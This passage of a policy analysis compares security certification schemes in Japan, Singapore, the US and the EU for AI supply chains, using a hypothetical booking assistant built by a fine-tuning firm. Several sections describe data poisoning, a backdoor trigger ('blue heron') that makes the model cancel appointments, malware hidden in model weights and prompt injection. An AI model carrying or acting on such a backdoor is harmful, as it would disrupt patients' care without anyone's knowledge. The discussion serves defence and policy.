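Access control matters most for the October attack on the gateway library LiteLLM. Cancelling the exposed master key would have kept the attacker out, and giving the AI agents a weaker token would have limited the damage. But LiteLLM's developers had already listed the key for cancellation and hadn't cancelled it, so a written rule alone might not have protected them.

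Better security practices at LiteLLM would have helped less in March, when the attackers got in through the security scanner Trivy. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, was one step further up the supply chain and most needed better controls then.

Installing updates promptly can even bring in malware, as both LiteLLM attacks showed. A company can wait a few days, as PyPI advises, and still meet a 14-day deadline, but none of the five controls includes such a wait.

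Hygiene standards also deal mainly with accounts that belong to people. In the consultation on the Japanese scheme, one respondent argued that the draft relied too heavily on the boundary between a company's network and the internet. The respondent wrote that many break-ins begin with stolen credentials, a contractor's account, a badly configured cloud service or a leaked API token (a key that programs use to reach a service). Another respondent found too little detail on managing keys at ★4. METI promised only to consider both comments. Its draft rule on user accounts named employees, agency workers and seconded staff, but not AI agents like those that held LiteLLM's most powerful token. An assessor could apply the rules on administrator accounts to such a token, but only if they thought to do so.

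### Why METI leaves out products

One respondent asked METI to reconsider its decision to assess only a company's own IT and not the products and services it sells. The respondent wrote that many recent supply chain attacks began in development environments, release pipelines, factory processes, or firmware and software updates. These may well need different measures from office IT, so the respondent suggested assessing them separately or setting a few minimum requirements. The respondent argued that a scheme that ignored them would no longer reflect the real threats.

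METI replied that it expects other schemes and guidelines to cover products and services. It added that companies must use a firewall or similar equipment to separate any network or device they exclude from the assessment. METI did not specifically address release pipelines or updates in its reply.

This choice makes sense because every company has computers, staff accounts and an internet connection, so the same list of requirements can serve a car-parts maker and a bank. A list that also covered products would need separate sections for brake software, payroll services and language models, and the scheme would need assessors who understood each one.

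METI's meaning of "product" is hard to apply to some AI vendors. It told another respondent that it assumes a product is something the company sells to customers and does not connect to its own IT. A brake pad fits this description, and so does a file of weights that the fine-tuning firm hands over once. A model that customers reach over the internet does not, because it runs on the vendor's servers while they use it. An assessor could examine those servers as company IT, but the model's behaviour would still be left to another scheme.

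It is unclear which other scheme that would be. Japan's star label for products covers internet-connected devices, so it would not cover a dataset or a file of weights. One respondent noted that the draft also left out bills of materials, vulnerability disclosure and the supply of updates, which EU product law requires. Another thought it gave too little coverage to flaws that spread through subcontractors, open-source software and shared components. METI said it would consider both points.

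Four respondents made proposals about AI, but none concerned companies that sell it. One wanted the assessment to cover a company's use of AI, including generative AI, because AI is a new kind of IT asset that can leak information or malfunction. METI said it would consider this too. Two others suggested using AI to make assessments cheaper or quicker, and a fourth wanted rules to protect publicly accessible information from collection by AI. If METI adopted the proposal on AI use, an assessor might ask which chatbots the fine-tuning firm's staff use, but would still have no reason to ask how the firm trains its models.

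### Do training and release systems count as company IT?

METI's scheme covers training and release systems, at least in principle. Its basic rules give a non-exhaustive list of the IT it covers: servers, the devices people work on, cloud services and network equipment, together with their software and settings. In the consultation, METI confirmed that "cloud services" includes rented computing capacity as well as finished online applications. The fine-tuning firm's training machines are servers, and it probably keeps its code and release pipeline on a cloud service, so a ★4 assessment can cover all of them.

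The firm may also be able to leave its training machines out by having just one division assessed. It would then have to keep traffic between that division and the rest of its network to a minimum. One respondent worried about weaknesses that remain outside such a boundary, and METI answered that the separation keeps their effects small. The separation does protect the firm's office from trouble on the training machines, but it doesn't help customers, who receive the models those machines produce.

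Buyers may not be able to tell from the public register which systems an assessment covered. A respondent complained that the draft gave "all networks" as an example scope description, and asked for entries that specify domains, sites and cloud accounts. METI said it would consider this when working out the details.

When a rating covers the training and release systems, some of its requirements apply directly to them. For example, one draft criterion barred developers from using their administrator rights in the live system. Respondents found the wording unclear, and one objected that in some companies the same people develop and run a system. METI explained that administrator rights from the development environment must not work in the live one. LiteLLM made roughly this mistake when it gave an experimental system a token that could change its real release process.

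Another draft criterion required companies to promptly remove administrator accounts that were no longer needed. METI let each company define "promptly", but hardly anyone would say LiteLLM cancelled its key promptly.

An assessor who finds all of this in order has good evidence that outsiders would struggle to break into the training machines. But the assessor has checked them only as ordinary computers, in the same way as the payroll machines.

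### Eleven risks compared with basic controls

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lists most of the risks in the table below. It omits leaked weights, silent model changes and harmful agent tools, which buyers of AI components also face. The middle column shows how far the five Cyber Essentials controls would deal with each risk if the vendor applied them properly.

| Risk | Basic controls | Why |
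|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff login | Cover it | Multi-factor login and closing old accounts address it directly |
| Known flaw in AI software | Cover it | The vendor has to install the fix for a serious flaw within 14 days |
| Malicious release of a library | Cover it partly | A scanner may catch it, but prompt updates can bring it in |
| Unsafe model file | Cover it partly | A scanner may recognise the harmful code, but the vendor may still use formats that can carry it |
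| Tampered model | Cover it partly | Access control keeps out most outsiders, but nobody has to check whether the weights have changed |
| Leaked weights | Cover it partly | The controls hinder intruders, but not an employee who needs the weights for work |
| Harmful agent tool | Cover it partly | A scanner may catch a malicious program, but not written instructions that misuse the tool's permissions |
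| Poisoned data | Miss it | The data arrives as a normal delivery, and nobody has to examine it |
| Silent model change behind an API | Miss it | The vendor's own staff make the change, and nobody has to tell customers |
| Private data drawn out of a model | Miss it | The attacker only asks questions, as any customer may |
| Unknown upstream supplier | Miss it | The controls apply to the vendor's own IT, so it needs no list of its suppliers |

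The controls work best against attackers who have to get in without permission, but they fail when everybody involved has permission, such as when a contractor delivers the dataset it was hired to produce or an engineer replaces a model as part of the job.

Even the risks that the controls cover can involve more than ordinary office equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that specialised AI processors give attackers more ways in through their drivers and built-in software. In several comments, respondents to the Japanese consultation asked METI to name drivers and built-in software in the rules on inventories and updates, and METI said it would consider this. A company with hundreds of AI processors needs such a rule more than an office, which can probably manage without one.

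Unsafe files can be hard to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate says an attacker can put malicious code in a script that runs after installation or while the program prepares its input. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the model's weights, where antivirus software may not look, and reassemble them when somebody loads the model. The model can still perform as expected. The agency says specialized scanners work against some of these methods, but Cyber Essentials does not require a company to have one.

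Private data can leak without a break-in. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker may be able to extract memorised training text from a model, or find out whether a record was in the training data. If the booking company's conversations came from real patients, either attack could reveal that someone had a hospital appointment. The agency advises developers to remove identifying details before training or to replace sensitive material with synthetic examples. These measures do not prevent extraction, but they make the extracted data less valuable to an attacker.

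For AI software and hardware, the Australian Signals Directorate mostly recommends the same measures as for any system, such as malware scans, limited permissions and signed drivers. Its recommendations for data and models are quite different. For instance, developers can filter out suspicious examples, train several models on different parts of the data so that one trained on poisoned examples may stand out, or compare a live model's answers with its earlier ones. A vendor could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate without taking any of these measures to protect its data and models.

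How much the missed risks matter depends on how often they cause harm, and the evidence on this is poor. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but doesn't explain how they knew. Poisoning is hard to detect, so some may have mistaken ordinary bad data for an attack, while others may have missed a real one. Even a tenth of the reported rate would be one organisation in forty. Another survey the agency cites found that AI-related data leaks had affected about 65% of organisations. The higher figure for leaks fits the view that buyers should worry about basic security first, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate surveys.

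### What ★4 would tell the booking company

If the fine-tuning firm holds ★4 and its training machines were in scope, the booking company can be fairly confident that the firm guards against stolen logins. According to METI, ★4 requires multi-factor login for administrators who connect over the internet and for anyone who uses systems with highly confidential information. It also requires the firm to keep logs, which ★3 does not, so investigators would have records to examine after a break-in.

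★4 also goes further than Cyber Essentials on leaked weights. Under METI's draft criteria, the firm has to list its most confidential information and record who is responsible for it, where it is stored and who may see it. The firm also has to detect and block intruders and stop its computers from contacting malicious servers. These measures are reasonable protection against theft if the booking model's weights are on the list. But the firm decides what counts as highly confidential, and it may list contracts and patient records but overlook the weights.

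★4 requires more than Cyber Essentials does on upstream suppliers, but it can still miss the most important one. The firm has to keep track of the outside systems it connects its own assets to. METI explained that this means systems that hold the company's data, and that visiting a website does not count. If the firm downloaded the base model from a public hub and stores nothing there, it could leave the hub off its list.

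The firm also has to check the security of its important suppliers at least once a year. The draft criteria identified these by whether they handle confidential information, whether the business depends on them and whether they can access the company's systems. The base model's developer receives no confidential information from the firm and has no access to its network, and the firm's copy of the model would still work if the developer closed. The firm could therefore probably earn ★4 without asking the developer anything, even though most of the booking assistant's abilities come from the developer's model and any backdoor in that model could survive fine-tuning.

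Poisoned data would also get through. The booking company's contractor supplied the conversations, so the fine-tuning firm might reasonably consider their quality the customer's responsibility. ★4 would require the firm to keep confidential conversations secure, but not to look for examples that teach the model to cancel appointments when it reads "blue heron".

The booking company doesn't need to worry about an unannounced model change as long as it runs its own copy of the weights. If it switched to a version hosted by the firm, an engineer there could replace the model after getting the proper internal approval, and the firm could keep its ★4 rating even if it told no customers about the change. The assistant might then start mishandling cancellations even though nobody at the booking company had changed anything.

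The booking company should therefore accept the star for what it covers, then ask whether the assessment included the training machines and the release pipeline, which base model the firm used and where it got the file. It should also ask what other data went into the training, who can approve a new version and whether the firm will announce changes in advance. METI's draft policy allows buyers to ask for additional measures where a star is not enough. One respondent feared that companies with a star would use it as an excuse to refuse further questions, but METI told another that it sees the scheme as a common baseline and expects companies to discuss anything else with each other.

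These extra questions create work. A company that sells supplier-assessment software told METI that large businesses would probably keep their own checks, and that the scheme might even add to the work. The company makes its money from such checks, but its point is a good one for AI, because the common list leaves out much that a buyer needs to know. If each of the fine-tuning firm's forty customers writes its own questions about base models and datasets, the firm will again have forty questionnaires to fill in, though shorter ones than before.

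## How are Singapore and the United States adding AI to their schemes?

If a scheme's rating included the questions about AI, the fine-tuning firm could avoid most of those questionnaires. In April 2025, Singapore added AI requirements to two existing marks for companies, but wrote them mainly for firms that use AI. In December 2025, the US Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements that cover model weights and training data. A year later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

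### Singapore's two marks

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), a government body, runs both marks, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust. Cyber Essentials is for small organisations with little security expertise. CSA consulted the British scheme of the same name when writing it, but the two are separate. Cyber Trust is for organisations that rely more heavily on digital systems. More than 500 organisations had at least Cyber Essentials when CSA launched the expanded marks, according to a minister's speech, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How* (Tan, 2025).

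Cyber Essentials has a single level. The applicant assesses itself, and then a certification body appointed by CSA checks the answers and may inspect documents. The applicant must meet every requirement, and the certificate lasts two years.

Cyber Trust has five tiers, which cover between 10 and 22 areas of security (domains), according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's (CSA) *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark*. CSA gives applicants a risk assessment framework to help them choose a tier. A firm works through a list of possible attacks and judges how far each one threatens it. An independent assessor then reads the firm's documents and checks whether its measures work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, as Japan's ★4 does, but Cyber Trust firms have an audit every year, while ★4 companies assess themselves in the years between.

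Singapore bases the tier on the applicant's own risks, whereas in Japan the buyer asks for a tier based on the harm the supplier could do to the buyer. The fine-tuning firm has a small office and few computers, so its risk assessment in Singapore might point to a low tier even though forty customers run its models. The booking company should therefore not assume that a tier that suits the firm also suits its customers.

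Both marks now have four parts: ordinary IT (which CSA calls "classical cybersecurity"), cloud services, industrial systems and AI. An applicant for Cyber Essentials must choose at least one part, and its scope statement lists the parts it chose. A company whose business is training AI models could leave out the AI part and still earn the mark, so a buyer should check that the statement lists "AI security".

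Finding an assessor for the AI part should be easy, since CSA has approved 12 of its 13 certification bodies to assess it. CSA also subsidises a small firm's first Cyber Trust certificate. For a firm with up to 20 devices, it pays at most 1,375 Singapore dollars towards the ordinary IT part and 225 towards the AI part. If the subsidies are roughly proportional to the fees, assessing AI adds fairly little work.

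### What the AI clauses require

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025), the certification document, contains 75 clauses, each with a column for AI. In most rows the column holds only a symbol, which means that the clause for ordinary IT applies to AI unchanged. Thirteen clauses have separate wording for AI, compared with about forty for industrial systems. Nine of the thirteen are mandatory. In the March 2025 edition, they require an organisation to:

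- list every AI tool or service it uses, including free public ones;
- record which datasets go into its AI tools, which datasets come out of the main ones, and which tool uses or produces each;
- judge whether the data it feeds to AI would do harm if it leaked, review that data for tampering, and review the output for manipulation or invented content;
- control what data people may enter into outside and in-house AI tools;
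- make sure employees report security concerns and "unexpected AI behaviour";
- include its AI logins and programming interfaces in its list of accounts;
- use secure settings in the environment where it deploys AI tools;
- keep audit logs for any AI tool that supports them;
- plan for AI incidents, such as an employee giving confidential information to a chatbot.

These rules are sensible for the booking company, which would have to list the assistant, record that patients' messages go into it, and check its answers for errors. If the assistant began cancelling appointments for no clear reason, staff would have to report it. Several rules also deal with "shadow AI", CSA's term for tools that employees use without the IT department's approval.

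The rules are much less useful for judging the fine-tuning firm. None of the clauses mentions model weights or training data. CSA wrote the AI requirements for users. It expects Cyber Essentials applicants to use other companies' AI and generally not to train their own, and Tan addressed the new material to "enterprises that have AI users". AI providers may also apply. CSA advises but does not require them to include product development, operation and maintenance in the scope, and it says the mark is not meant to certify products.

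The clause on input data comes closest to covering data poisoning. An assessor might treat the contractor's labelled conversations as input, since the fine-tuning firm feeds them into a training program. But the clause is about data used in AI tools and services, so the firm could reasonably argue that it applies only to finished tools. Even if the clause did apply, a review could easily miss the poisoned examples.

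The firm must also have a process for approving new software. For AI, CSA says this process "may" include checking the provider's security and track record, or scanning for malicious code. CSA defines "may" as a permission, so the firm could approve a base model from a publisher it knew nothing about and still meet the clause.

Singapore's Cyber Essentials mark improves on Japan's ★4. The fine-tuning firm could probably leave the source of its base model off the lists that ★4 requires. Under Cyber Essentials, it must list all its software, including software from outside vendors, and CSA recommends recording the publisher and version. That list would very likely include a downloaded model, so the firm could at least tell the booking company which base model it used.

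The other improvement is that CSA requires a firm's list of accounts to include service accounts, which programs use, and access to AI tools. METI's draft rule on user accounts named only people. The powerful token that LiteLLM gave its AI agents would have belonged on the list that CSA requires. CSA also requires a firm to change an account's password if it suspects that someone else has obtained it.

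Cyber Trust covers AI in its list of possible attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a language model that the organisation uses by putting malicious instructions in its input. This example also concerns a user of AI. Cyber Trust still suits the fine-tuning firm better than Cyber Essentials, because CSA expects some applicants to train their own models and the assessor tests whether measures work. The booking company would have to ask whether the firm had considered the risk of poisoned training data.

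### The version for technology vendors

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also developed a separate version of Cyber Essentials for technology vendors. According to CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Essentials Mark*, it applies to vendors that IMDA has pre-approved under SMEs Go Digital, a programme that helps small firms adopt digital technology.

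The mark is becoming compulsory for these vendors. IMDA encourages them to hold it, or an equivalent such as Cyber Trust or ISO 27001, when they apply to the programme, and requires it by their annual review (IMDA, *Cyber Essential Mark*). A vendor that fails the review may lose its appointment (IMDA, *CEM Guide for Vendors*).

IMDA also asks whether the certificate shows that the vendor has suitable controls in both its organisation and "the solution you are submitting". This makes it harder for a vendor to rely on a certificate for its head office when it builds the product elsewhere. To offer the booking assistant through the programme, the fine-tuning firm would have to show that the assistant had such controls too. But IMDA's question is about protection against common cyber threats, which do not include a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

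In April 2025, Tan said that CSA was considering whether to also require the marks from government vendors with access to sensitive data or systems. The requirement could include their subcontractors, whereas METI leaves it to the direct supplier to deal with subcontractors.

### The three levels of CMMC

The US scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is compulsory for the defence contractors it covers, but since July 2026 the Pentagon has largely left them to assess themselves. The scheme protects government information on contractors' computers, and a contractor's level depends on how sensitive that information is.

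| Level | Information | Requirements | Who was to assess | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an approved outside body, depending on the contract | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive unclassified information that needs the most protection | Those of Level 2 and stricter ones | Government assessors | Suspended |

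The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in November 2025. It planned to start the next phase, with outside assessments, on 10 November 2026, but suspended that phase on 13 July. Contracting officers must remove the outside and government assessments from both existing contracts and new tenders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the security requirements, and the Pentagon will carry out some assessments of its own.

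The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, blamed the cost. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) states that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Regulatory Oversight (2026) cites an estimate by the US Small Business Administration that certification by an outside body could cost a small firm about $593,800.

The Pentagon asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, cites press reports on the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses. In those summaries, companies often complained about the cost of software, specialised systems and paperwork, and about not knowing which information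 they had to protect. Some also complained about assessment fees. The pause seems to have removed the outside check but left much of the cost, because contractors still have to pay for the software and systems.

CMMC has no AI requirements of its own, and it can leave out an AI vendor because it covers only contractors that handle government information. Suppose a military hospital bought the booking assistant, and the fine-tuning firm delivered it without receiving any government information. The Pentagon would have no reason under CMMC to assess the firm, even though a backdoor in the model could disrupt the hospital's appointments.

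### What section 1513 would add

Section 1513 of the defence law for fiscal 2026, which Congress enacted on 18 December 2025, would close this gap. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework covers each system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). These components include the source code, the weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

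The requirements would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the Pentagon. If the military hospital bought the assistant, the requirements would cover the fine-tuning firm, its weights and the labelled conversations. The contractor that supplied the conversations and the developer of the base model have no agreement with the Pentagon, so the requirements would not apply to them directly. The framework must address supply chain risks, so the Pentagon could make the fine-tuning firm check both suppliers, but the law does not specify how.

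The law names counterfeit parts and data poisoning as examples of supply chain risks. The framework must also address insider threats, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. It must cover staff training, continuous monitoring, and incident reporting.

This list includes several risks that basic controls miss or cover only partly, such as poisoned data, tampered models and leaked weights. It does not mention unannounced model changes by the vendor, which is surprising because the Pentagon feared Anthropic might make such changes to Claude. The law does refer to "adversarial tampering", but that would probably not include an update that the vendor's own managers approved.

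Congress also told the Pentagon to make the requirements proportional to the damage that theft of the technology or tampering with it would do to national security or foreign policy. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own most sensitive computers. The requirements should also fit the contractor's task as far as practicable, so a company that only stores model weights need not follow rules written for one that trains models.

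Focusing on the most capable systems works better against theft than against poisoning, because a thief wants the best model, while a saboteur may prefer a modest one that makes important decisions, such as a small model that sorts intelligence reports. The Pentagon could still set strict requirements for such a model because of the damage tampering would do, but it would have to consider both the model's use and its capability.

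The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security requirements against their cost and how much they would slow AI development. A contractor could cite this provision to argue against a requirement it found too expensive.

The Pentagon must build the framework, as far as feasible, as an "extension or augmentation" of existing ones, including CMMC. It must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. Building on CMMC should save contractors from preparing for two unrelated assessments, but it ties the AI requirements to a programme that the Pentagon has partly suspended.

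### Where the Pentagon's work stands

Congress asked for a progress update on the framework but set no deadline for finishing it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) gives the update's due date as 16 June 2026. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the framework or of a draft procurement rule. The Pentagon may have delivered the update without publishing it, since it was meant for congressional committees.

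Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 defence law and has only recently come into effect. It took nearly six years to reach contracts, and at first it required only self-assessments. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

Section 1512 of the same law gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide security policy for its own use of AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must cover malicious code in model files, tampering, leaked data, supply chain attacks and several ways of manipulating or copying a model through its inputs.

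Section 1512 also ordered a review of how well the Pentagon secures its AI, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps in protection and assess the risks of the AI software in use, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published three weeks before the deadline, argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon. The report's findings do not seem to be public, and it is unclear whether Congress received them. They would be useful to other buyers because few organisations of the Pentagon's size have had to list the weaknesses in their AI security.

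The future of CMMC is also undecided. A task force had 60 days from July to recommend reforms, and Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described several short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined. Hive Systems says the options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of the suspended phase. The Pentagon had not approved any of them by 30 October.

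If outside assessments do not return, the AI requirements may well start with self-assessment too. Self-assessment would be a weak check on training data, because a firm that had not noticed poisoned examples would report in good faith that it had none.

The same defence law also provides for checks on the models themselves. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to develop standards for model performance, testing procedures and security requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. If the Pentagon carries out both sections, it could have evidence about both the company and its product.

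### How the two approaches compare

| | Singapore's marks | CMMC in late 2026 | Section 1513 as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | A company or part of one, and for some vendors also the product | Contractors' protection of government information | AI systems, their components and the contractors that handle them |
| Obligation | Voluntary for most firms | Compulsory for contractors with such information | Compulsory once procurement rules change |
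| Assessor | An outside body appointed by CSA | Mostly the contractor itself | Undecided |
| Depth on AI | Safe use of AI tools | No specific requirements | Includes weights, training data, poisoning, tampering and theft |

Singapore's approach is more useful to a buyer today than the United States' because assessors are already checking firms against it. An ordinary firm can understand its AI clauses without hiring a machine learning expert, and the same assessor can check them along with the scheme's other clauses. But the AI clauses are easy to adopt partly because CSA left out the hardest questions about suppliers.

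Congress chose better things to assess but left the Pentagon to work out how to check them. An assessor can see whether a firm restricts access to its model weights, but it is far harder to establish that nobody has poisoned a dataset. A framework that only required "protection against data poisoning" would leave each assessor to decide how much protection was enough.

The booking company could combine the two now by asking the fine-tuning firm for Cyber Trust certification with AI security in scope, and using the components listed in section 1513 as headings for its remaining questions. It would then have an outside assessment of the firm's ordinary security, and the firm's own account of its weights, data and testing.

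### Audits under the White House Accord

Six much larger companies have agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026 that they have to hire the auditors by the end of that month.

It is not yet clear whether the auditors will look at the six companies' own suppliers, such as data-labelling firms and software libraries. Even if they look only at the companies' own practices, they could examine how each company chooses and checks its suppliers. The booking company could eventually learn something from the audits about the developer of its base model, if that developer is one of the six and publishes the results. The audits would not cover the fine-tuning firm.

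## Can product rules and AI security standards cover what company ratings leave out?

A government can set product rules or support a standard for AI development instead of extending a company rating. Europe now has both a product law and an AI security standard. The standard covers models and data much more thoroughly than Japan's ★4 or Singapore's marks do, but it is voluntary. EU product law is compulsory, but most of its security duties start only in December 2027, and it covers hosted models and datasets poorly.

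### The European standard for AI security

The standard is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document with 13 principles. The government planned from the start to submit it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

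ETSI assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt models, system operators put them to use, and data custodians keep data intact and control who may use it. The fine-tuning firm is therefore a developer, the booking company is an operator, and the contractor that labelled the conversations is probably a data custodian. These roles suit an AI supply chain better than Singapore's clauses, which CSA wrote mainly for users of AI.

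Companies that only resell other people's models fit less well into these standards. The UK code says they are "not likely to be in scope" and refers them to the government's codes for software and cyber governance. ETSI omits this statement but doesn't define a role for resellers either, although a careless reseller could pass on a tampered file.

In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers must assess the risks of outside components, check and clean their data, keep training separate from live systems, and test every model they release. They should, but need not, use independent testers, share the results with customers, and test again after a major update. The fine-tuning firm could therefore meet the standard by testing its own model, without sharing the results with customers.

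A buyer would also find it hard to verify a firm's claim that it follows the standard. ETSI was still developing a specification for assessing compliance in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no related EU directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), so following the standard does not seem to give a company any automatic credit under EU law.

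### What evidence would satisfy the standard?

Some provisions require documents and others require tests. The difference matters because a firm can have all the required documents for a model that nobody has tested.

| Provision | Who must act | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the use of a poorly documented model | Operator | A memo with the reasons | Document |
| Record where public training data came from | Developer | A list of sources and how the developer used them | Document |
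| Publish hashes of model files | Developer | A hash that matches the delivered file | A check the buyer can repeat |
| Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | Developer and operator | Scores for that version | Test result, with no pass mark |
| Announce model updates in advance | Operator | Dated notices to users | Document |

ETSI published a guide in May 2025 with examples of how to meet each provision. In one example, a company finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub. The model raises fewer false alarms than any other, but it has no documentation and its developer can't provide any. The company may still use the model if it writes down its reasons and includes a comparison with other models.

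This is a weak barrier to an attacker, who could plant a backdoor in a model that scores very well and leave its documentation blank. But the standard also requires a risk assessment and safeguards. The company in the example scans the file for malicious code, tests the model with hostile inputs, tries it on low-risk cases first and hires former members of the team that developed it. These steps would reveal more than the memo, though they could all miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

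The provision on evaluations sounds stricter, but the guide allows the maker of a chatbot app to consult other people's evaluations of a language model instead of running its own. A link to a public ranking might be enough, even though the ranking doesn't measure how well the model handles hospital bookings. Better evidence would be the results of, say, 500 test conversations about making, moving and cancelling appointments, with the hash of the exact model tested. Such a test would catch a model that fine-tuning had broken, but probably not one that cancels appointments when a message contains "blue heron".

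Records of public training data help mainly after an attack. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It recommends that they record at least the address of each page and when they copied it. If researchers later report that a website carried poisoned text during one week in May, the developer can search its records for that site and week. The booking company's conversations came from a contractor, so the recommendation on public data does not cover them. The firm must keep an audit trail for all its datasets, but ETSI only recommends that it include the sources of fine-tuning data in its documentation and make this available to customers.

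Perhaps the most useful provision for the booking company requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs in other systems. ETSI's guide uses the example of a chatbot connected to a booking system, and suggests examining what would happen if the chatbot used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. If the calendar tool let the assistant cancel only the logged-in patient's appointments, a backdoor could do much less damage, even if nobody ever found the trigger.

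### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test it regularly and provide security updates. Most will check their own products against these requirements and then add the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. Only some categories, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

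According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting product security since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of either. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. TechTarget counts the introduction of malicious code into a product as a severe incident. A tampered release like LiteLLM's in October fits that description, although the Act has special rules for open-source software.

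The reporting duty also covers products sold before it took effect. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. A vendor that never looks for poisoned data will therefore have none to report.

The Act also requires manufacturers to take enough care that components from other suppliers do not make their products insecure. According to a summary of the European Commission's FAQ by Sorena, a compliance vendor, components do not need a CE mark, and the right amount of testing depends on a component's role and risk. The fine-tuning firm could therefore use a base model from a public hub, but it would have to show that it had taken suitable care. One usual precaution, checking a component against a database of known vulnerabilities, works well for a software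 library but would rarely reveal a backdoor in a model.

It is less clear which AI components count as products. The Act covers software components sold separately, such as a commercial agent tool, but it defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. It is debatable whether model weights sold on their own fit this definition, and a dataset almost certainly does not.

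Hosted models are another gap. The Act covers remote services that a product needs in order to work, as the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu notes, but only if the manufacturer developed them or had them developed. If a supplier sold the booking assistant as software and ran its own model for it, the Act would cover both. If the software instead sent each message to a model rented from an unrelated provider, the Act would normally not cover the provider's service, even though it produced every answer.

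### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

These duties depend on what the system is for. An assistant that only books routine appointments would probably not be high-risk, but one that decided which emergency patient a doctor should see first would be. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, so the base model's developer might have security duties even if none applied to the booking assistant.

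The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

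Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and their makers can keep selling new copies of the same design. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15. If a system is intended for public authorities, its suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

For the listed uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, so the maker of a recruitment system would check its own work. National authorities will approve each outside assessor for particular technologies, using a list of codes in the AI Act. Generative AI has its own code, and agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies. This should help prevent an assessor with expertise only in face recognition from certifying a chatbot.

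The amended AI Act also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, so manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice. But the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are general and do not name data poisoning. Its introductory text tells makers of high-risk AI to consider poisoning in their risk assessment, and how well they address it will depend largely on how seriously they take that instruction.

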